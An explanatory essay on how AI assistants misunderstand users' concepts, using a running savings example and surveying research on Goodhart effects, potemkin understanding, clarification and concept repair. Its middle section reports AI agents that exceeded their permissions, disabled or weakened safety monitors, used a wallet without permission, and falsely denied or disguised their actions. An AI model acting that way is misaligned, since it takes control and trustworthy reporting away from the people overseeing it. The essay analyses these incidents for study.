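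Suppose the values of the honest products to her are spread evenly between 0 and 100 points, and the assistant scores these products as she would. It gives a fraud 200 points, although a fraud is worth 0 to her. The assistant compares *n* products picked at random from a very large market and chooses the one it scores highest.

The chance that no fraud is among them is 0.999ⁿ, and the best of *n* honest products is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The average value of the assistant's choice to the woman is therefore

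0.999ⁿ × 100*n* / (*n* + 1).

| Products compared | Chance of including a fraud | Assistant's average score for its choice | Average value to the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 92 | 90 |
| 30 | 3% | 100 | 94 |
| 100 | 10% | 109 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 163 | 37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 200 | 0 |

The woman does best when the assistant compares about 30 products. Beyond that, the assistant's scores keep improving while her results get worse. The two concepts agree on 99.9% of products in every row, so an evaluator who checked 100 random products would have a 90% chance of finding no disagreement.

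This is a form of Goodhart's law. In Brunnermeier's words, a proxy that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure of performance". He illustrates it with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that uses up all available resources to make paperclips, because its objective gives no value to anything else.

The example depends on the assistant scoring frauds too high, and on those frauds scoring higher than every honest product. If the assistant had instead wrongly given a few excellent products a score of 0, a longer search would have done the woman almost no harm, because it would still have found other good ones. Brunnermeier points out that many current agents don't simply maximise one score when people use them, since their instructions, permissions and monitoring also affect what they do. Training is more like the search in the table, because it reinforces whatever earned the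 highest reward over a very large number of attempts.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

A system can also define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

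*Potemkin understanding* is named after the façades of Potemkin villages and has a mathematical definition. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions, called a *keystone*, can therefore rule out all the mistakes that people make. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its *f* differs from *f*\*.

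The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
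| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or does not fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, scores 1.

Mancoridis and colleagues then tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken concept or no consistent concept. They had each model produce an example and later judge whether the example was valid. On average across nine models, about 11% of the judgements contradicted the original answer (a score of 0.22 on a scale where 1 is as inconsistent as guessing). GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2%.

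Being consistent did not guarantee that a model used a concept correctly. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but failed 52% of the editing tasks. It may have a stable concept that differs from the human one, or it may have difficulty with editing in general.

The study's main weakness is that it did not give people the same tasks. A psychology student who can define the sunk cost fallacy may still disagree with experts about whether a Reddit post contains one. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that they say no person who understood the concept would make, but examples can't show how often people fail. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so failure rates may be lower for current systems.

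The 32 concepts did not include money. In an invented case of the same kind, an assistant explains that savings are "accessible" if the owner can withdraw them when she needs them, then recommends the seven-year solar shares as accessible savings for the roof. Asking it for a definition would not have revealed the problem. The form of the question affects how good the match appears, as it did with the models that could rate a word's emotional content but left it out of their own lists.

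### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Many of these failures may disappear as models become more capable. A long-standing objection is that capable AI systems will understand what people mean, and that the danger lies in the goals the systems pursue.

Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* answers people who thought a superintelligent AI would be too clever to misinterpret a request to make people happy. Bensinger agreed that it would understand the request, but argued that this would not make it comply. Its goals would come from the way people had built it, perhaps when it was still too simple to understand the word "happy". If they had given it a faulty definition, it could later recognise the fault and have no reason to correct it.

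In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge the morality of everyday situations reasonably well, long before any AI system was superintelligent. Developers could use judgements like these as a training target instead of defining human values by hand. Barnett took this as evidence that specifying what people value is easier than some alignment researchers had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 itself cared about those values.

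Yudkowsky replied that he and his colleagues had never expected AI systems to lack this knowledge. He thinks getting a human concept into a system's picture of the world is much easier than getting the system to aim at it, and that language models are evidence only of the first.

This reply is correct but incomplete. The pawnbroker who exploits what a wedding ring means to its owner doesn't need a better explanation of marriage. If a system can already predict what people would call a good use of money but acts against that judgment, teaching it more about the concept will not help.

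However, Barnett's proposal makes concepts more important in one respect. If developers train a system to produce outcomes that a language model rates highly, the language model's concept of a good outcome becomes the target of a powerful search. That concept would then need to match the human one in rare and extreme cases as well as everyday ones, for the same reason that 99.9% agreement did not protect the woman from fraud.

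"Doesn't care" also covers several conditions. An assistant with no goal that conflicts with the woman's could know her concept and still apply an ethical investor's because preference training favoured it. A sentence about the roof might be enough to correct that assistant, but it would not correct a system pursuing a goal of its own. Even an assistant that cared only about the woman's wishes would have to work out what she meant by her first message.

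### What an agent may do without asking

In 2026, whether AI systems misunderstand people or disregard them became a practical question. An agent's *authorised scope* is the set of actions its user has permitted, and instructions rarely list them all. If a woman hires a builder to replace her roof, he can assume that he may put up a ladder, but not that he may charge a new boiler to her account. Whether he may buy extra timber is less clear, so a sensible builder might phone her first.

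OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release it. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when that might be unsafe.

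Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing "laziness", the company's term for giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but become worse at staying within scope, which suggests that training may have changed how readily the model stops to ask without changing its concept of permission. The improvement and the decline could also have had separate causes, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate what had gone wrong.

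On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents based on other models and working on internal programming tasks had weakened systems that monitor for misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that one agent decided that an instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat also covered safety notifications. The other removed a monitor while copying code and later wrongly denied it.

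OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but had taken routine programming instructions as permission to weaken them. By that account, the agents misunderstood how much the instructions allowed. But OpenAI also said it had no satisfying explanation, and it was still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

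### Misread or disregarded?

Some kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If the agent misread the limit | If the agent disregarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Its prediction, before a similar task, of what the user would allow | Wrong | Right |
| Its behaviour once the instruction states the limit outright | Stays within the limit | May still cross it |
| Its account of what it did | Usually accurate | May leave out or deny the action |

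Press accounts of the October incidents provide evidence only for the last row, and that evidence is ambiguous. A false denial could be an attempt to hide something or a careless error about a long piece of work. The agents reportedly considered the safeguards, so they had not simply overlooked them, but the report doesn't show whether they believed they had permission or were looking for an excuse. As Brunnermeier notes, a model's stated reasoning is another output and may not describe what caused the action.

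The direction of an agent's errors could also help explain them. An agent that was merely unsure what its instructions covered would sometimes be too cautious, for instance by asking permission to send a safety alert that everyone expects it to send. The incidents that reach the public all involve too little caution, but this is weak evidence of a tendency to evade monitoring, because an unnecessary question rarely makes the news. An agent with an overly broad concept of permission would also consistently show too little caution.

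EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says Research Model Used a Wallet Without Permission on Sepolia* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model paid fees from a cryptocurrency account it had no permission to use, and did not mention it in its final report. Sepolia is a test network whose coins are not meant to have any market value. The model may therefore not have counted the coins as somebody's money, in which case it had no reason to mention using them. It may equally have recognised that the coins belonged to someone else and left the payment out of its report for that reason.

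Evidence of disregard is stronger when a system disguises its actions. Brunnermeier describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which is hard to explain unless the system represented, in some form, that people would object. The institute had switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, so the 8% of runs is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

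Public reports therefore can't settle the question for the October incidents or for GPT-6.1 Astra. A fair test would require giving the agent many similar tasks, with the limit worded in different ways, and recording how often it stayed within the limit. Outsiders may get closer to such evidence. OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin independent evaluations of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

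## How conceptual gaps can be found and repaired

Outside evaluators can measure how often an AI agent oversteps its instructions, but the person who gave an instruction is often better placed to correct a misunderstanding of it. She has to notice the misunderstanding, work out where it lies and fix it without disturbing anything else. Several methods help with parts of this work, and each requires a different starting point.

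### Repair in conversation

Subramonyam and colleagues use the term *alignment game* for an exchange in which two collaborators try to repair a difference between their frames. It starts when something shows that their frames differ, such as a proposal that one of them did not expect. One party makes a *move* to diagnose or correct the difference. The other accepts the move, rejects it, counters it or adopts part of it, and the two then check whether the result suits the task. The game ends when the remaining differences no longer affect the work, or when the parties give up.

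The framework lists 34 moves in three groups. Some change the situation, meaning the information a collaborator works from. Others change the reasoning, for instance by suggesting an analogy or an imagined case. The rest change the frame directly by adding an attribute or setting a weight. A hypothetical repair of the $10,000 request could use all three kinds.

| Stage | Move | What it acts on | What happens |
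|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Flag | Situation | The woman rejects the solar shares as no use to her |
| Diagnosis | Present | Displayed frame | The assistant lists what it considered: return, emissions and labour conditions |
| Repair | SpecifyContext | Situation | She explains that the money is for a roof in eighteen months |
| Diagnosis | Counterfactual | Reasoning | The assistant asks what she would do if the builder could start after twelve months, and she realises she would want the money then |
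| Repair | SetConstraint | Frame | She rules out anything she can't cash in by month twelve |
| Repair | SetWeight | Frame | She asks it to consider emissions only when two products are otherwise about equal |
| Check | SpecifyOutput | Situation | She asks for the access date and largest possible loss of each product, and finds a savings certificate that suits her |

The framework's lists of moves omit "present", but its worked examples include it. In one, a teacher finds that a quiz generator picks unimportant material. The system shows that it rates importance partly by how often a name appears in the text, and the teacher removes that attribute.

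The woman and her assistant do not need to come close to full agreement. In the earlier example with two attributes, an assistant that gave "harm avoided" a weight of 0.65 would only have to lower it to about 0.61 to choose the certificate, even if the woman's weight was 0.1. A larger correction could do damage. If she told the assistant to ignore ethics, she would get her roof fund, but the assistant might also drop its rule against forced labour, which she may well share.

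The best way to repair a conceptual gap depends on how precisely the user has located it. A user who knows only that an answer feels wrong may learn more from comparing two alternatives than from rewriting her request. Users currently do most of the work of finding and repairing these gaps, but Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that a system could start the clarification when its interpretation of a word is uncertain.

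Nobody has yet tested the framework with users, and Subramonyam and colleagues call for studies of whether it makes repair easier than ordinary prompting and editing. A displayed frame might not match anything inside the model, so the assistant could leave emissions off its list and still rank products by them. The woman could test the display by changing one entry and checking whether the recommendations change as they should.

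Other kinds of explanation need similar checks. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) described experiments on methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a classifier's answer. Some methods produced almost the same highlights for a trained network as for one with randomised internal numbers. LIME, the method that showed a classifier relied on snow for its "wolf" label, worked in some of the later tests Kim described and failed in others, and users couldn't predict which.

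### Asking before answering

A system could avoid some repairs by asking what a request means. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether ten language models do this, using 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The models asked for clarification even less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages.

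The title's claim that models know about the ambiguity is a little strong. Most of the models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, which suggests that they call too many questions ambiguous. A model that called 70% of questions ambiguous at random would correctly label 70% of the ambiguous ones. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged the models from asking for clarification. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful over admissions of uncertainty, but they did not test this.

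People often called a question ambiguous because its scope was open, as when "where" could mean a continent or a single battlefield. Models gave that reason much less often and were more likely to point to a shared name. "Good use" also has an open scope, so models may be more likely to miss its ambiguity.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people also seldom ask about ambiguous language, apparently because speakers leave things vague to save time. When people did ask, they usually acted first and then checked that they had done the right thing. Language models, especially those that reason before answering, were more likely to ask. Acting first works well when a mistake is easy to undo, but poorly for decisions such as buying shares that can't be sold for seven years.

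Neither study measured whether asking clarifying questions improves the result. Su and Cardie found that, without the Wikipedia passages, models answered 54% of clear questions correctly and 46% of ambiguous ones. This difference gives only a rough idea of how much clarification could help, because the two groups contained different questions. Su and Cardie also cite work from 2023 that trained models to write clarifying questions and used these to improve later answers.

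A simple calculation shows when a question is worth its cost. If *p* is the probability that the assistant has misread a request, *L* the loss from acting on the misreading and *c* the cost of asking, it should ask when

*pL* > *c*,

assuming that the answer would settle the matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the woman needs her money within seven years, and that locking it away would cost her $2,000 in loan interest. The expected loss is $400, far more than a minute of her time is worth. The same 20% chance of choosing the wrong colour for a $1 birthday card would cost 20 cents, so the assistant should just choose. The rule fails if the assistant has never considered that she might need the money, because it will then treat *p* as zero and never ask.

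### Comparing categories

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find gaps that nobody has thought to ask about. The method uses an existing, human-written hierarchy of concepts and the probability that a model gives to each possible answer. It adds up these probabilities at each higher level, so that confidence in "poppy", "rose" and "tulip" all counts towards "flower". The method assumes that a model tends to confuse things it treats as similar. If the model's uncertainty disappears one level up, its categories match the human ones there.

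The method measures uncertainty as entropy, *H* = −Σ *v* log *v*, where each *v* is the probability of one answer. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 bit when it gives two answers equal probability. *Abstraction match* is the average fall in entropy from a lower level of the hierarchy to a higher one. The following example uses an invented hierarchy for a household budget.

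| The model's two answers, at 50% each | Entropy among products | Entropy among categories | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings certificate and instant-access account (both "saving") | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Solar shares ("investing") and a gift to a climate charity ("giving") | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

If the second pattern recurred, it would suggest the model groups these options by something the hierarchy leaves out, such as their effect on the climate. But if an environmental charity had drawn up the hierarchy, both options might fall under "climate", and the second row would also score 1 bit. So the result depends as much on the chosen hierarchy as on the model.

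Boggust and colleagues encountered this problem with an image classifier that confused sharks with whales and dolphins. Their hierarchy classed sharks as fish and the other two as aquatic mammals. Confusing them would be a serious error in a zoology program, but it is reasonable when sorting tiny photographs. Other parts of the hierarchy fitted the classifier well. When the classifier was uncertain whether a picture showed a baby, boy, girl, man or woman, grouping those labels as "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty.

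Researchers can also use the method to examine data before training a model. Four medical-coding specialists compared the labels on 3,372 hospital notes with an official classification of diseases and procedures. They found that the labels relied heavily on catch-all "unspecified" codes, which a model trained on the notes might learn to overuse. The classification itself was partly at fault, and the World Health Organization made the codes more specific in its next edition.

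The method infers a model's categories from its uncertainty, so it reveals little when the model is confident. It also needs a suitable hierarchy, which few everyday concepts have. Only seven experts took part in the case studies, and Boggust and colleagues did not compare the method with alternatives.

### Extending a concept to new cases

A concept can break down outside the conditions that shaped it, a problem the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls *model splintering*. In his proposed remedy, *concept extrapolation*, a system works out several ways of extending the concept that all fit its past examples. It can then look for cases where they disagree, and ask a person or act cautiously.

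Suppose every savings account that a woman has called "accessible" let her withdraw money on any day without a fee. A new account also allows withdrawals on any day, but charges 5% of the amount withdrawn. Her past judgements fit both "available on any day" and "available without loss", but the new account meets only the first description, so asking her whether it is accessible would help show which she means. A system that had learned only one of the two meanings would have no reason to ask.

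Armstrong and his colleagues tested an agent built on this idea in CoinRun, the game in which ordinary agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* reports that the agent pursued the coin in its new positions without any new reward information. But a coin and the end of a level are easy to tell apart, and the researchers knew which distinction mattered. Savings products differ in hundreds of ways, most of them irrelevant to the woman, and the interpretations the system generates may not include the right one.

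### New words

Sometimes the language has no word for what one side means. In her talk, Kim gave the example of the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that is stronger than liking but weaker than love, never romantic, and slow to grow. She said she would have to explain a good deal of Korean culture before a foreigner could truly understand *jeong*. She argued that people and machines have even less in common, so each probably has concepts the other lacks.

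*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for such concepts. The paper accepts that a long description might capture any concept, but notes that it would be awkward to describe a house in full each time instead of saying "house". A new word also discourages people from assuming that a pattern inside a model matches the human concept it resembles.

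One method adds a new token to a model's vocabulary and places it in ordinary requests, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the new token's vector, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. In one test, researchers asked Google's Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It chose 5 or 7 so often that it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target in 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance in ten guesses (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69). A new word trained to mean "varied" made Gemma's guesses much more diverse.

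Another new word stood for Gemma's own standard for a good answer. The researchers trained the word on answers that Gemma had rated highly and answers it had rated poorly. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers written to be extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 to answers written to be extremely "not good". An answer of the second kind could be a refusal, even to a request for a tiramisu recipe. These results reveal a little about Gemma's standard, though it rated most answers 4 whatever their quality.

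In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small version of Gemma seven new words, with meanings such as "single-sentence" and "flattering". They scored each word by how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a word that brought the average down to about 2 would score 98%. They also asked the model what each new word meant, then replaced the word in the request with the model's reply.

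| What the request contained | Average share of the difference closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| The model's own description of the word | 83% |
| The best single synonym the model offered | 39% |

The second row weakens the case for new words, because a description in ordinary English did nearly as well. The seven meanings were also already familiar to people, since the researchers got the training answers by asking another model in plain English. A harder test used a concept without a simple English description: answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. In that test, a new word gave some control, while showing the model examples generally failed.

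One of the synonyms revealed an unexpected gap. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that meant "single-sentence", and asking it for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. A person would hardly take "lack" to mean "brief", so replacing a new word with the model's own synonym can expose meanings that a dictionary would not suggest.

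Knowing the name of a concept is not enough to understand it, as the example of jeong shows. The method also requires access to a model's internal vectors, which users of most commercial assistants do not have. Hewitt and Tafjord's team used 2,100 training answers for each word. The woman could not give nearly as many judgements about what counts as a good use of her savings, so creating a personal word for it would require a method that learns from far fewer.

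### Definitions in developers' documents

Developers can try to settle the meaning of a word for all users at once. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the model considerations to weigh rather than a formula for "harm". These include how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether the person at risk has consented. The document generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules, and illustrates many of them with sample requests and better and worse replies.

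Written definitions let outsiders see what a developer intends and object to it. But each definition explains a word with other words that also need interpreting. The woman could get her money back from the solar cooperative after seven years, so someone has to decide whether the harm to her counts as reversible. If she approved the purchase without reading about the lock-in, someone has to decide whether she consented. Sample cases help only with situations that resemble them.

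A model may also state a definition correctly but fail to apply it, as in the study of Potemkin understanding. Training a model to recite its developer's account of harm more accurately would not necessarily make it better at recognising harm.

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher LaCroix (2024) argues that robust value alignment requires communication in language. Simple signals can coordinate simple aims, but language lets people state complex ones as precisely as they need to. He points out that parents already raise children, who are agents with human-level intelligence that parents can control only to a limited extent, and teach them norms largely by talking. This is a good argument for using conversation rather than fixed scores to align AI systems. However, children also share meals, illnesses and money worries with the adults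 who teach them the words, so language could be necessary for alignment but not sufficient.

### Who notices, and whose concept counts

Most repairs begin only when someone notices a problem, and people can easily miss misunderstandings when they assume that others share their concepts. The woman might accept the solar shares because the proposal sounds sensible, and discover the lock-in when the builder sends his bill. If an assistant misread one request in 50 and she carefully checked one answer in ten, she would catch a mistake about once in every 500 requests.

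Checking more ordinary requests would help, but the woman would spend most of her time on answers that were already right. Concept extrapolation and comparisons of categories are meant to direct attention to where disagreement is likely. An easier precaution is for the assistant to say in one sentence how it has interpreted a request before it does anything expensive or hard to undo. "I am treating this as money you won't need for seven years" would have been enough to alert the woman, even if the assistant had never doubted its interpretation.

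Finding a gap also doesn't settle whether the system's concept or the person's should change. LaCroix repeats a distinction between the technical problem of giving a system the right values and the normative problem of deciding which values are right. Concepts raise the same two problems. Boggust and colleagues warn that formal hierarchies favour knowledge that is easy to write down, and may strengthen the views of people who already have the authority to write it. For example, doctors differ in how they group diseases, so a model that matched an official classification could still group them differently from the doctor using the model.

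When the woman is spending her own savings, her idea of a good use should normally prevail, within the limits set by the law and other people's interests. An assistant that knows more about emissions can tell her about them without redefining her request. It is less obvious whose meaning should prevail for a word such as "harm", because her choice may affect people outside the conversation. Subramonyam and colleagues say that repair between a user and a system should not make individual users responsible for settling questions of fairness or social values.

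Even people in the same household can disagree about what a good use of money is. If the $10,000 is in a joint account and the woman's husband would rather help their daughter pay her rent, the assistant could understand both of them perfectly and still not know what to do. It could show them where their frames differ and leave the money alone until they decide. But waiting would not be neutral, because the roof would keep leaking and the rent would still be due.
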